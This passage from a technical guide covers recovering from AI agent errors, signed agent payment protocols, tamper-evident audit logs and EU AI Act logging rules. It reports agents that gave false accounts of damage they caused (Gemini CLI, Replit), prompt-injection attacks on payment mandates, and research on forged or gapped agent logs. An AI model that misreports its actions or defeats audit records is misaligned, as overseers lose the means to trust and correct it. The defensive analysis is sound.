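The last condition limits the repair to orders that this run changed. Without it, the statement would also reopen orders that a clerk had properly archived after 14:01. The retailer can repair the orders using the old values in the effect records, and needs a backup only if those records are incomplete or the agent has deleted a whole table.

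Sometimes the whole database has to be restored to an earlier state, and it then no longer matches external systems. Refunds that Stripe paid between 14:01 and 15:00 are missing from the restored tables. A customer who was refunded $100 of a $480 order at 14:30 could ask again, and the agent would find no earlier refund. Requests that the relay has already sent may also reappear in the outbox as unsent. Their idempotency keys prevent a second payment only while Stripe retains the keys. The retailer should therefore keep the agent switched off until someone has compared the restored tables with Stripe's list of refunds. Intent records have to be stored outside this database, or the restore will erase them too.

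A backup is useful only if the agent can't delete it. PocketOS lost its backups along with its database because an agent could delete both. Vanlightly's *Remediation* recommends read-only backups and data stores that keep earlier versions. For the retailer, this means keeping backups under a separate account whose credentials neither the agent nor the executor holds.

Vanlightly also argues that the repair may need to come from outside the agent, because the confusion that caused the damage can spoil the repair too. For example, a user asked Google's Gemini CLI, a programming agent, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked and destroyed the files by moving them one by one to a place that didn't exist. When the user asked it to reverse the operation, it searched for the files in the folder that had never existed.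 Replit's agent wrongly reported that a rollback was impossible, but the owner tried one anyway and got the data back. In both cases the agent's account of the damage was wrong, so a person or a fixed program should decide what to restore.

### What nobody can undo

Restoring data doesn't reverse what people and other systems did in response to the incorrect data. Suppose the agent cancels the wrong order, which was for the last espresso machine in stock. The website offers the machine for sale again, and another customer buys it. The retailer can set the first order back to "paid", but two customers have now bought the same machine.

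Sagas by design let other work read the result of a step before its compensation runs. Atomix runs reversible actions immediately, so outside systems can also see them before the commit. Mohammadi and colleagues accept this limitation in order to work with existing services. Whether an action is reversible therefore depends partly on who reads the result and how soon. A retailer can correct an order's status overnight without consequences if clerks look at it only in the morning, but if warehouse software reads it every minute, the original change may be permanent after two minutes.

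The retailer can use a provisional status to keep other systems from acting too early. If the agent sets the order to "cancel_pending", and the website puts a machine back on sale only when the status is "cancelled", a wrong cancellation does no harm until a person or program confirms it. The retailer loses a few minutes of possible sales during the delay. This works for the retailer's own software, which its programmers can change to wait for confirmation, but not for a supplier that receives every status change and decides for itself how to respond.

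Information is even harder to take back. If Dana reads an email containing another customer's address, the retailer can't undo that by deleting the copy on its server. The agent may also retain false information after the data has been corrected. A note in its long-term memory that Dana has already had her refund could lead it to refuse her next request, months after an employee repaired the order. Ding and colleagues therefore ask whether people can roll back not only a stored item but also what the agent derived from it and the decisions it affected. Whenever the retailer reverses an action, it needs to search the agent's memory for that action's run identifier, which is possible only if the agent saved the identifier with the note.

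## Payments and orders placed by agents

The retailer can keep most of the evidence of what its own support agent does, but when a customer's shopping agent buys something, the evidence is split among several companies. The agent's provider has the chat, the retailer has the basket, and the customer's wallet and card network have the payment. The company that received the money may refuse to return it, and the customer may later deny having approved the purchase. Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* that a purchase can break the customer's instructions even when every step is valid by itself.

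Signed permissions are the main way to control agents' purchases so far. The customer signs limits on what the agent may buy, and software at the shop and the wallet checks the purchase against them. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) has a detailed public specification for this, now in version 0.2.

### Signed limits for a pair of shoes

Suppose Dana asks a shopping agent to buy blue trail shoes from the retailer within the hour, for at most $200. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* calls a signed permission a mandate. An open mandate contains limits, while a closed mandate authorises one particular purchase. Dana needs two open mandates, here in simplified form:

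```json
{"mandate": "checkout, open",
 "items": [{"id": "RUN-BLU-080", "title": "Trail Runner, blue",
            "quantity": 1}],
 "merchants": ["retailer"],
 "agent_key": "key-71c", "expires": "2026-12-04T19:00:00Z"}

{"mandate": "payment, open",
 "max": 20000, "currency": "USD", "payees": ["retailer"],
 "for_checkout": "hash of the mandate above",
 "agent_key": "key-71c", "expires": "2026-12-04T19:00:00Z"}
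```

The purchase then takes six steps:

1. The agent drafts both mandates. A confirmation screen displays them, Dana approves with her fingerprint, and the screen's software signs them. AP2 forbids the use of a language model in this screen.
2. Dana puts her phone away. The agent assembles a basket, and the retailer signs an offer with the item, the price of $189 and the return policy.
3. The agent's software writes two closed mandates, one for the basket and one for the payment, and signs them with the key named in Dana's limits. Both contain a hash of the retailer's offer.
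4. The wallet that holds Dana's card checks the payment against her limits and releases a payment token.
5. The retailer checks the basket against its own offer and Dana's limits, then passes the token to its payment processor.
6. The processor checks that the token belongs to this basket and takes the $189. The retailer and the processor each sign a receipt.

If Dana stays on her phone, she approves the finished basket and doesn't need the open mandates. AP2 notes that an ordinary checkout can often do the same job in that case.

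The hash stops a thief from using the payment mandate for a different basket, and a stolen copy of Dana's limits is useless without the agent's key. The limits also reduce the damage a manipulated agent can do. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can fully prevent prompt injection and treats every language model involved as a potential attacker. A hostile product page could manipulate Dana's agent, but the agent could still buy only this shoe, from this shop, for up to $200. With only a price limit, it could have bought anything the retailer sells within that amount.

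AP2 defines the price limit in cents, but one example in its documentation gives a maximum of 100.50. A developer who copied it would set a limit of about one dollar. The agent could also sign two different baskets under the same limits before either purchase goes through. An idempotency key would not prevent this, because the baskets are separate requests. AP2 forbids the agent from signing both, and it permits but does not require the wallet and the processor to refuse the second basket. A cautious wallet should always refuse it.

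### Who can produce the evidence

| Record | What it contains | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout mandate and receipt | Item, price, terms, the retailer's answer | Shopping agent, retailer |
| Payment mandate and receipt | Amount, payee, card, result | Shopping agent, wallet, card network, payment processor |
| Chat | What Dana asked for | Agent's provider, outside AP2 |

This division protects Dana's privacy because the card network doesn't have to learn what she buys. In a dispute, the hash of the offer connects the two halves. But only the shopping agent has both, and AP2 doesn't specify how long anyone must keep the records or how another company can request them. The retailer should therefore store the offer, the mandate and the receipt with the order. It has to keep the exact encoded text because a reformatted copy would produce a different hash.

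If Dana denies having approved the purchase, the strength of the evidence against her depends largely on who signed for her. An outside issuer, such as her bank, can vouch for the confirmation screen, or the agent's provider can sign on her behalf after she confirms. Having the provider sign is easier to set up but gives weaker evidence in a dispute about the agent's error, because the evidence comes from the company that may be at fault.

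### What security researchers have found

Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, catalogued 48 threats to AP2 version 0.2 and rated eight of them high-risk in at least one type of deployment. They found no complete public deployment, so they built test systems and demonstrated attacks that covered all eight. An attacker can get a valid signature on a purchase the customer didn't want just by manipulating the product data, tool results or messages that the agent reads before anyone signs.

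Jiang and colleagues looked for gaps in the specifications of AP2 and three other protocols. They modeled the protocols mathematically and had a program search for message sequences that break a stated requirement, such as the rule that each delivery must follow a payment for the same item. Their 86 checks reproduced 46 known or calibration cases and produced 40 new findings. The team confirmed ten of the new findings with working attacks or other executable tests. A finding means that the specification allows a bad sequence, though a careful developer may still prevent it. Software that follows the specification may therefore still be unsafe for the retailer.

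### OpenAI and Stripe, Visa and Mastercard

The Agentic Commerce Protocol, by OpenAI and Stripe, uses a restricted payment token. Dana would choose the shoes in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Key concepts*, OpenAI then sends the retailer's payment provider a one-time request with a maximum amount and an expiry time, based on her selection. The provider returns a token, and OpenAI passes it to the retailer, which remains responsible for the sale. Jiang and colleagues explain that the token works for only one shop and one checkout session. Because OpenAI sets the maximum amount, the retailer would probably need OpenAI's records of what Dana had selected if she denied the purchase.

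Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol is meant to help shops tell approved agents from unknown bots. VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* reports that Visa vets each agent before the agent receives its own signing key. According to Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol Specifications*, the agent signs its requests and the shop verifies them with the agent's public key. The signed message also indicates that the agent wants to view or buy a specific product, but the protocol does not prevent an approved agent from buying the wrong one.

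Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google and made it compatible with AP2. According to The Paypers' *Mastercard introduces Verifiable Intent co-developed with Google*, Verifiable Intent confirms that the customer approved the basket if they are present. If they are absent, it gives the shop enough information to decide whether to ask them again.

| Protocol | Who issues the credential | What the retailer can check | Records and who keeps them |
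|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Confirmation screen signs the limits; wallet issues the token | Item, seller and basket against the limits | Signed mandates and receipts, divided among the companies |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | Retailer's payment provider, at OpenAI's request | Whether the token covers this amount and checkout | Retailer keeps the checkout, provider the payment |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa approves the agent, which gets a signing key | Whether the request came unaltered from that agent | The signed request, if the retailer stores it |
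| Verifiable Intent | Designed to work with various wallets and networks | What the customer approved | A shared log of authorised actions |

All four are still developing. In April 2026, Google and Mastercard contributed AP2 and Verifiable Intent to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards group. Its payments working group, chaired by representatives of Mastercard and Visa, will develop both further, according to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026). The latest stable version of the Agentic Commerce Protocol also dates from April. But in March, OpenAI retired ChatGPT's Instant Checkout, the protocol's first large use, after only about a dozen Shopify merchants had adopted it, according to *ACP Agentic Commerce Protocol explained* by the payments company Eco. Visa runs a programme in which banks test agent payments with live cards and real merchants.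 Mastercard and the bank Santander completed a live agent payment in March.

Permissions for repeated purchases are harder to check. Suppose Dana lets an agent spend a total of $300 a month across two cards in separate wallets, and it pays $200 with one and $150 with the other. Each payment is below $300, but the total is $350. AP2 requires whoever checks a budget to count earlier payments, but a wallet may only have records of its own. EMVCo, a standards body owned by six card networks, has proposed "Intent Services", a shared layer where companies could look up what a customer authorised and the current state of that authorisation. The draft was open for comment until 30 September 2026 and is not yet binding.

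Agents also buy through ordinary shop websites, where they may have the only record of the terms displayed (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, *Get In, Decide, Prove*, 2026). In the paper's automated assessment of 330 online shops, the published information was enough to determine the full price at only 18. An agent with a $200 spending limit should therefore save the final checkout page before it pays, and stop if the page doesn't show the total.

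### A $189 purchase in the wrong size

The shoes arrive in size 8. Dana wears a 9 and wants her money back. AP2 prescribes the checks for a dispute: recompute the hash of the retailer's offer, compare it with both closed mandates, test the purchase against Dana's limits and match each receipt to its mandate. Here every check passes:

```text
authority   Dana's limits name key-71c, which signed the purchase
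amount      $189 <= $200
time        bought at 18:22, limits expired at 19:00
item        limits permit RUN-BLU-080, basket contains RUN-BLU-080
```

The mistake is in the last line, because `080` is the retailer's code for size 8. The agent put the wrong item number into the limits, and Dana approved them. The title beside the number, "Trail Runner, blue", doesn't mention a size. AP2's own example has the same weakness. Its item number includes a women's size 9, but the title in the limits gives only the model and colour. No title gives the size until the retailer's later offer, which a customer who has left doesn't see before the payment.

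The signed records can't establish what Dana wanted. She may have typed "size 9", or she may have forgotten to give a size. If a customer won't be present for the purchase, AP2 requires the agent to repeat its understanding of the purchase to her before she leaves, so a copy of that exchange would be the best evidence. But the company that holds the chat also provides the agent, which may have caused the error.

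In other versions of the dispute, the signed records are more useful:

| Size in the limits | Size in the signed basket | Size in the box | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8 | 8 | The retailer didn't check the basket against the limits |
| 9 | 9 | 8 | The warehouse packed the wrong pair |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | The agent misread the request, or Dana made a mistake |
| Any | 8 | 8 | The limits were too broad, or Dana never gave a size |

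A photograph of the box would help with the second case, because the signatures cover what the retailer offered, not what it shipped.

### Who bears the loss

If the retailer's signed offer includes 30-day returns, Dana can send the shoes back no matter who made the mistake. Liability matters more when the seller doesn't accept returns. TinyFish's *When the first agent purchase gets disputed* gives the example of an agent that books the wrong flight within a $500 limit. The account is valid and the merchant processes the payment correctly, so the usual question in a card dispute, whether the cardholder authorised the transaction, doesn't identify the error.

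Card networks differ on who pays for an agent's mistaken purchase. Visa's April 2026 rules hold cardholders responsible as though they had made the purchase themselves, according to TinyFish's *The chargeback form has no box for this*. The rules also call for payment instructions defined by the cardholder and require order confirmations to be kept on file for 120 days, but neither requirement would necessarily preserve Dana's chat. American Express has committed to cover erroneous purchases by agents registered on its network, according to The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments*. Dana might therefore recover her money with one card but not with another, even with the same evidence.

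American law may not help the customer much. TinyFish writes that Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic payments, generally presumes consent when a customer has given an agent her credentials. It is less clear how that presumption applies if she signed narrow limits and never gave the agent her card number.

AP2 doesn't assign liability either. Its documentation describes the mandates as evidence that card networks can use when they decide who is responsible. Chargebacks911, a payment-disputes company, argues that the existing dispute process assumes a person made the buying decision. The company has a commercial interest in making that argument, but Dana's case supports it, because she authorised the payment but didn't choose the size.

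The retailer can prevent many of these disputes before payment. It can put the size in every item title, so the customer has a chance to notice it on the confirmation screen. AP2 also lets a seller bring an absent customer back to approve the finished basket. The retailer should do this every time for goods it won't take back.

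## Protecting the record from loss and alteration

When Dana disputes a refund, the retailer keeps the log and also has an interest in what it contains. Other people can rely on the log only if it has three separate properties:

| Property | How the retailer's log could lack it |
|---|---|
| Complete | The agent also refunded $100 to a stranger, and no entry exists for it |
| Unaltered | An employee later replaces the approver's name with a colleague's |
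| True when written | The tool's code recorded "refund succeeded" after Stripe had refused |

Cryptography mainly serves the second property. It lets an auditor check that an entry hasn't changed since the software sealed it. It can't reveal that an entry was never written, and it protects false entries just as well as true ones.

### A hash chain with three entries

The basic tool is a hash chain, in which each entry contains the hash of the one before. The software calculates an entry's own hash from its number, its text and the previous hash. Here are three entries for the $480 refund, with invented hashes of only four characters:

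```text
no.  text                          previous   own hash
1    intent: refund 48000 cents    0000       a41c
2    approved by employee-0093     a41c       7be2
3    Stripe paid refund re_5Tn     7be2       19d0
```

Suppose employee-0093 regrets the approval and wants to blame employee-0107. An auditor recalculates every hash from entry 1 onwards, so the forger has to keep making changes:

| What the forger changes | First check that fails |
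|---|---|
| The name in entry 2 | Entry 2 now gives the hash `c05f`, but it contains `7be2` |
| Entry 2's own hash as well | Entry 3 names `7be2` as the previous hash, but entry 2 now has `c05f` |
| Entry 3's previous hash as well | Entry 3 now gives the hash `e816`, but it contains `19d0` |
| Entry 3's own hash as well | None |

*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes an agent permission system that uses a chain like this. The system's check also reports whether a number is missing, a link is wrong or an entry's text has changed, which helps an investigator tell a deletion from an edit.

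The forger must rebuild every entry from the altered one to the end. The calculation involves no secret, so anyone who can write to the whole log can do this. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured a median of 48 microseconds per entry for their recorder. At that speed, rebuilding a million entries takes less than a minute.

Removing entries from the end of the log is even easier. Without entry 3, the first two entries still form a valid chain, and the refund appears to have been approved but never sent.

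### Entries that are missing or false from the start

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a hash chain exposes a record that was already wrong when the program wrote it. They added a chain to the log of aider, a coding agent, and made its framework leave out the model's reply in 14 runs and add an invented sentence in another 14. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

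Gaps also occur without such interference. SWE-agent, another coding framework, accepts one tool call per reply. When a model sent several at once, or a call with an invalid argument, the framework rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. With one model, this left gaps in 19 of 28 runs, though the logs looked orderly. Reading a log carefully is a poor substitute for having a second record to compare it with. When Dai and colleagues altered one place in each of 115 logs, panels of three people flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the originals. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals.

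Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that better signatures can't reveal actions missing from the log. Suppose a retailer states that every refund above $200 had an approval. In one possible history, this is true. In another, the agent also made one refund above $200 without approval and wrote no entry. The signed log is identical in both histories, so a test that reads only this log must give the same answer. If the test confirms the statement, it is wrong in the second history.

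To confirm the statement, an auditor needs a record that neither the agent nor the team running it writes, such as Stripe's list of refunds. The auditor can disprove it with only one proven refund above $200 and a complete, independent list of approvals that doesn't include that refund.

Dai and colleagues built a second record of this kind, using software outside the framework's control to log the traffic with the model, the programs that ran and the files that changed. They checked each record against the other, much like the nightly comparison of database changes with intents, and found all 28 bad logs. In a stricter test, with a different model and rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs.

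A second record can contain the same false information as the first. In one experiment, the framework changed a failed test result to a pass before the model saw it, so the false result also entered the record of model traffic. The outside software had separately recorded the test program's exit code, which revealed the change in all 11 cases. Similarly, if a refund tool falsely reported "refund succeeded", that report would also enter the model provider's copy of the conversation, so an auditor would still need Stripe's own record.

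### Signatures and hashes held by others

Keyed hashes make the chain harder to rebuild because a forger needs the secret key. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports 500 attempts to alter short logs protected by keyed chains. The check detected all of them because the attacker never had the key. None of the five kinds of alteration tested removed the last entry, a change that even a keyed chain can miss.

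Anyone who can check a keyed hash can also create one. A digital signature is better when outsiders need to check the log, because the log software signs with a private key and Dana's bank needs only the public key to check the signature. Neither the agent nor the executor should hold the private key. But the retailer still holds it and could rebuild the chain and sign it again.

To rule that out, someone else has to hold part of the evidence. A full copy at another company also protects against loss, but that company then stores the customers' data. The latest hash is enough to detect changes, because it depends on every earlier entry. If the retailer sends `19d0` to its auditor at 14:10, the third entry in any later copy of the log must still have that hash. The auditor can also detect entries deleted from the end of the log, as long as the last hash sent covers them. Entries added after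 that hash can be changed without detection, so the interval between hashes determines how much an intruder can rewrite.

*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that outsiders must still trust the retailer if the retailer controls the append-only log. One alternative is an independent timestamp service, which receives only a hash, adds the time, signs both and returns the result. *Mandato* (2026) describes a system for enforcing signed permissions, which timestamps batches of log entries in this way. The paper also proposes using "qualified" timestamps, which EU law presumes to be intact. Its claim that an auditor can then verify completeness without trusting the operator goes too far. By Zhao's argument, that can apply only to entries that reached the log, not to actions that nobody logged.

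A timestamp proves that a version of the log existed at a certain time, but not that it was the only version. A dishonest retailer could keep two logs, have both stamped and later produce the more convenient one. The auditor should therefore receive every stamp when the service issues it.

### Merkle trees

Suppose the auditor has the latest hash of a million-entry log, and Dana's bank wants proof that the approval in entry 2 belongs to it. With a simple chain, the bank has to follow the links through every later entry. A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter. The software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one hash remains, called the root. With four entries, the proof for entry 2 looks like this:

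```text
h1, h2, h3, h4 = hashes of the entries
H12  = H(h1, h2)
H34  = H(h3, h4)
root = H(H12, H34)

bank receives:    entry 2, h1, H34
bank calculates:  h2, then H12, then the root
```

The bank compares its result with the root that the auditor holds. Each doubling of the log adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof:

```text
2^20 = 1,048,576, so a million entries need 20 hashes
proof:      20 × 32 bytes         = 640 bytes
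whole log:  1,000,000 × 512 bytes = 512 MB
```

The bank also doesn't see the entries about other customers.

*NovaFabric* (2026) traces these methods through decades of research on timestamps and secure logs. A later form of the Merkle tree also gives a short proof that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's. Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs of the certificates that identify websites, already uses such trees across the internet. NovaFabric combines a signature, an independent timestamp and a Merkle tree for agent records.

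### Agent Flight Recorder and the case for a blockchain

The recorder that Bindschaedler and colleagues presented in September 2026, Agent Flight Recorder, puts every entry into a hash chain. After every 100 entries it builds a Merkle tree and hashes the tree's root together with the value for the previous batch:

```text
R(t) = H(root of batch t, R(t-1))
```

If someone deletes a whole batch of entries, the next value no longer fits the sequence. The recorder publishes each value on a public blockchain, a shared record that many independent computers maintain and no single company can rewrite. The operator keeps the entries themselves.

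Recording an entry took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. About one entry in a hundred took roughly 30 milliseconds because the recorder was preparing a blockchain transaction. That preparation could run in the background.

The fees depend heavily on the blockchain. From measurements on a test network, the team estimated $6,885 per 100,000 entries on Ethereum, and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. The retailer's 2,000 refunds produce about 40,000 entries a day:

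```text
40,000 / 100 = 400 batches a day, or one every 3.6 minutes
Ethereum:         400 × $6.885  = $2,754 a day
cheaper network:  400 × $0.0023 = $0.92 a day
```

An intruder could then rewrite only the last few minutes of the log undetected. The team tested this protection by altering a log of 10,000 entries at ten different places:

| Alteration | Plain log | Hash chain | With Merkle trees | With blockchain |
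|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry changed or deleted | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Entries reordered | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Second version of the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain missed only changes to the last entry. The Merkle trees caught these because the 10,000 entries divided evenly into batches of 100, so the last entry was already in a finished batch. The trees don't protect entries in an unfinished batch. The team acknowledges that detecting whether entries were removed from the end of the log after a break-in requires a copy on another machine.

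The team didn't compare the blockchain with a timestamp service or a public log, so the last row shows only the value of publishing a hash anywhere outside the company. The team considers write-once storage enough for internal audits, and says a timestamp service or a public log may be better for companies that have agreed on an auditor. It considers a public blockchain justified when the parties to a dispute never agreed on anyone to trust.

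Even then, the parties must agree beforehand which blockchain account belongs to the retailer, or the retailer could publish two logs under two accounts. They also need the disputed entry, which the blockchain doesn't contain. For disputes with Dana or her bank, an independent timestamp that goes straight to an auditor should be enough. A blockchain might help when the retailer's agent deals with the agent of an unknown company and neither side accepts the other's auditor.

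### Who can write to the log and delete from it

Hashes reveal damage but don't repair it, so the retailer also needs ordinary access controls.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend isolating agents so that they have no write access to logs. The agent in their scenario that wiped the firewall logs did have such access. In the retailer's system, the executor can send its entries to a log service on another machine. That service's database account needs only two rights:

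```sql
GRANT SELECT, INSERT ON audit_log TO log_service;
```

This account lets the log service add entries but not change or delete them. An administrator of the log database can still do both, so the people who run the agent and the orders database should not also administer the log. The retailer can then copy finished batches to write-once storage, which blocks changes and deletions until a set date. Anyone who can shorten that period can destroy evidence early, so a separate administrator should control that setting too.

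The agencies also recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. The policy gate should apply this rule even when the agent has permission to delete files. Some requests will be legitimate, for example when the legal retention period has ended or an entry contains a password by mistake.

The system in *aiAuthZ* can delete personal data without causing the chain to fail its check. It stores sensitive content in separate, encrypted columns, and the chain covers only a hash of the content and the decision. When the retention period ends, the software clears the encrypted columns and adds an entry about the deletion.

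Software can't clear columns in write-once storage, so the retailer has to destroy the encryption key instead. In Agent Flight Recorder, destroying the key for a single entry isn't enough, because anyone with the key for the whole batch can recalculate it. Independent random keys would make it easier to erase one customer's data.

### Entries lost under load

A log can also lose entries without an intruder. When two programs write to one file without coordination, both may find the same end position, and one then overwrites the other's entry. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, measured losses of 9.66% of records with two simultaneous writers and 31.32% with eight.

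A hash chain doesn't prevent entries from being lost before they join it, and it doesn't reveal the loss, because the remaining entries still fit together. The chain can also be damaged when several processes write to it at once, because two of them may read entry 3 as the latest and each add an entry 4.

The remedy is to let only the log service write to the log:

1. Each sender numbers its own entries before sending them.
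2. The service queues the entries and writes them one at a time. It adds the hashes and waits until each entry is on disk.
3. It confirms the entry to the sender. The executor doesn't act on an intent until it has this confirmation.
4. If no confirmation arrives, the sender tries again with the same number, and the service ignores duplicates.
5. A separate program raises an alarm when a number is missing.

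```text
executor-1    41   42   43   44
executor-2    17   18        20     19 is missing
```

The senders must number the entries themselves, because the service can only number the entries that arrive. If the last entry is lost, no gap appears until the next one arrives, so each sender should also report its latest number every minute. PostgreSQL's built-in counters are unsuitable because they skip numbers when a transaction rolls back, which would cause false alarms.

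An alarm after a minute is more useful than the nightly comparison, because the sender may still have the missing entry and be able to resend it.

### A proof of one entry per decision

The log service can't store an entry that the policy gate never sends. A programmer might add a new reason for refusing refunds and forget to log those refusals. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, June 2026) rules out this mistake with a mathematical proof.

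In Sterling's design, agents can only propose changes. A single piece of ordinary code checks each proposal against fixed rules, then approves it, rejects it or passes it to a person. The proof covers every kind of step that a program in a small formal language can take. Only three kinds change the log, one for each of these decisions, and each adds exactly one entry without editing earlier ones. The entry for a rejection names the rule that caused it.

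The proof assumes that the program is well typed, meaning that every operation receives the right kind of data, and that the deciding code handles one proposal at a time. The proof doesn't cover the software around this code, including whatever records signals from other companies, and it treats the log as a mathematical list rather than a file on a disk. For Dana's refund, the theorem guarantees an entry for the decision to pay. It doesn't guarantee that Stripe paid, that the entry survives a disk failure, or that no other program used the Stripe key.

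Sterling extends the result to decisions by people, but the extension assumes that all other activity stops while a person decides. If each of the retailer's 60 held refunds waited 14 minutes, as Dana's did, the agent would be stopped for 14 hours a day. The retailer could treat each order as a separate system, so that only the order under review has to wait, but the guarantee would then not cover rules that span several orders, such as the hourly limit on refunds.

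## What law and official guidance require to be kept

Most of the law on record-keeping applies whether an agent or a clerk carries out the action. Older rules on accounts, card payments and patient data already cover many agents. The European Union's AI Act adds logging duties written for AI, but they don't start until December 2027 and will cover only "high-risk" systems, which wouldn't include the agent that refunded Dana's $480.

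### Three articles of the AI Act

Under the Act, a provider develops an AI system and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, while a deployer uses the system in its work. A retailer that builds an agent for its own use is both a provider and a deployer.

Article 12 governs how a provider designs a high-risk system. The text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page requires the system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must help people notice when the system presents a risk or has changed substantially, follow its performance after release, and monitor its daily operation.

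The article lists required log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must contain the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result. The provider of an agent that rejects job applicants has no such list and has to work out which events serve the three purposes. The article doesn't expressly require logs to include the old values of a changed row or the name of an approver.

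Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs. The period must suit the system's purpose and last at least six months, according to a law firm's copy of the text (activeMind.legal, *Article 19*). The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. Banks and other financial institutions that already have record-keeping duties under EU financial law must include the logs in those records.

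Both duties cover only logs the company controls. If a software vendor hosts a hiring agent and stores its logs, the employer may have only its own database records to keep. The employer's contract should therefore give it a right to copies of the logs, because Article 26 also requires the employer to monitor the agent and report serious incidents.

### When the duties start

The logging duties for listed uses such as hiring were due to start on 2 August 2026. A few days before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready:

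```text
2 December 2027   uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit
2 August 2028     products under EU safety law, and their safety components
2 August 2030     older high-risk systems intended for public authorities
```

A system already in use on the date the rules take effect is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so a vendor that sold one copy before that date can keep selling the same design. Agents may not stay exempt for long, and a company that often replaces its agent's model, or gives it tools for new databases, should expect to lose the exemption.

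### When an agent counts as high-risk

Whether an agent is high-risk depends mainly on the purpose its provider specifies, as the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* explains. Writing to a database or moving money does not make an agent high-risk. The Commission's *Article 6* gives two routes to high-risk classification. The first covers products that need an outside safety assessment under EU law, and the safety components of such products. The second covers the uses listed in Annex III, which according to the National Law Review include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

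| What the agent does | High-risk? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds $480 and updates the order | No | Annex III doesn't list refunds |
| Ranks job applicants and records rejections | Yes | Employment is listed, and the agent profiles people |
| Copies a new employee's address into the payroll table | Probably not | It is a narrow procedural task |
| Assesses a person's ability to repay and lowers the credit limit | Probably yes | Credit assessment is listed |
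| Enters a credit limit that a bank employee has chosen | Probably not | The agent doesn't influence the decision |

The payroll agent benefits from an exception in Article 6. A system with a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or rights. The article names four such cases:

- the system performs a narrow procedural task
- it improves work that a person has already finished
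- it looks for deviations from earlier decisions, without replacing a person's assessment
- it prepares material for an assessment

A provider that relies on this exception must document its reasoning before it releases the system, and must register the system.

The exception never applies to a listed system that profiles people, which means evaluating them automatically using their personal data. But profiling alone doesn't add a use to the list, so a refund agent that estimates which customers are likely to cheat is still unlisted, although data protection law applies to it.

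Agents that alter infrastructure are harder to classify. The 2026 regulation narrows the term "safety component" by making a component's safety function depend on the provider's stated purpose. Its introduction excludes functions that serve only efficiency, automation or convenience. But the definition includes any component whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. An agent that adjusts pumps to save electricity might therefore count as a safety component if a wrong setting could burst a water main.

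The regulation mentions agentic AI by name in only one place, a list of codes for the organisations that assess high-risk systems. The code shows that an assessor is competent to examine the technology, but it doesn't classify agents as high-risk. The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026, but the Commission's checklist still refers to a draft, so it remains uncertain whether borderline systems count as high-risk.

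### The standards for AI logs

Companies will probably learn what Article 12 means in practice from two technical standards, one international and one European.

The international standard is ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. ISO describes it as a set of common capabilities, requirements and an information model for recording events in AI systems. It reached the final draft stage in spring 2026, according to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026). ISO's catalogue has since listed it as "under publication", with up to seven weeks of production work left, while StandICT.eu still lists the final draft. A company should check ISO's catalogue before citing the standard in a contract.

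The European standard, prEN 18229-1, is further from completion. The draft went out for comment on 28 May 2026, and CEN, the European standards committee, plans to publish the standard on 30 May 2027, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework*. That would leave providers about six months before the first duties start. If the EU cites the standard in its Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system built to it meets the requirements of the Act that it covers. The German technical association VDE explains that the European draft refers to ISO/IEC 24970 for help with the details.

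Three of the draft's definitions matter for agents:

- **Event.** This includes an expected change that does not occur. The log of a high-risk agent might therefore need to show a permitted database update that never reached the database.
- **Traceability.** The logs must allow an authority or the provider to verify that the system ran as the version released and within its intended purpose. An investigator who wants to know who approved one payment needs more than that.
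- **Harm.** This means injury to people's health or interference with their fundamental rights. Damage to property counts only if it can lead to one of these, so a wrong refund would normally not count at all.

If a system could cause irreversible harm, the draft also requires the provider to keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. For a hiring agent, that could be much longer than six months, because a rejected applicant may not learn of a discriminatory pattern until years later.

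Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, offers a guide to record-keeping for companies that want to start before the standards are ready. The guide isn't legally binding, and AESIA planned to update it after the 2026 changes.

### Older rules that already apply

A company that must document a clerk's action usually has to document the same action by an AI agent. Finance, card payments and health care each have such a rule.

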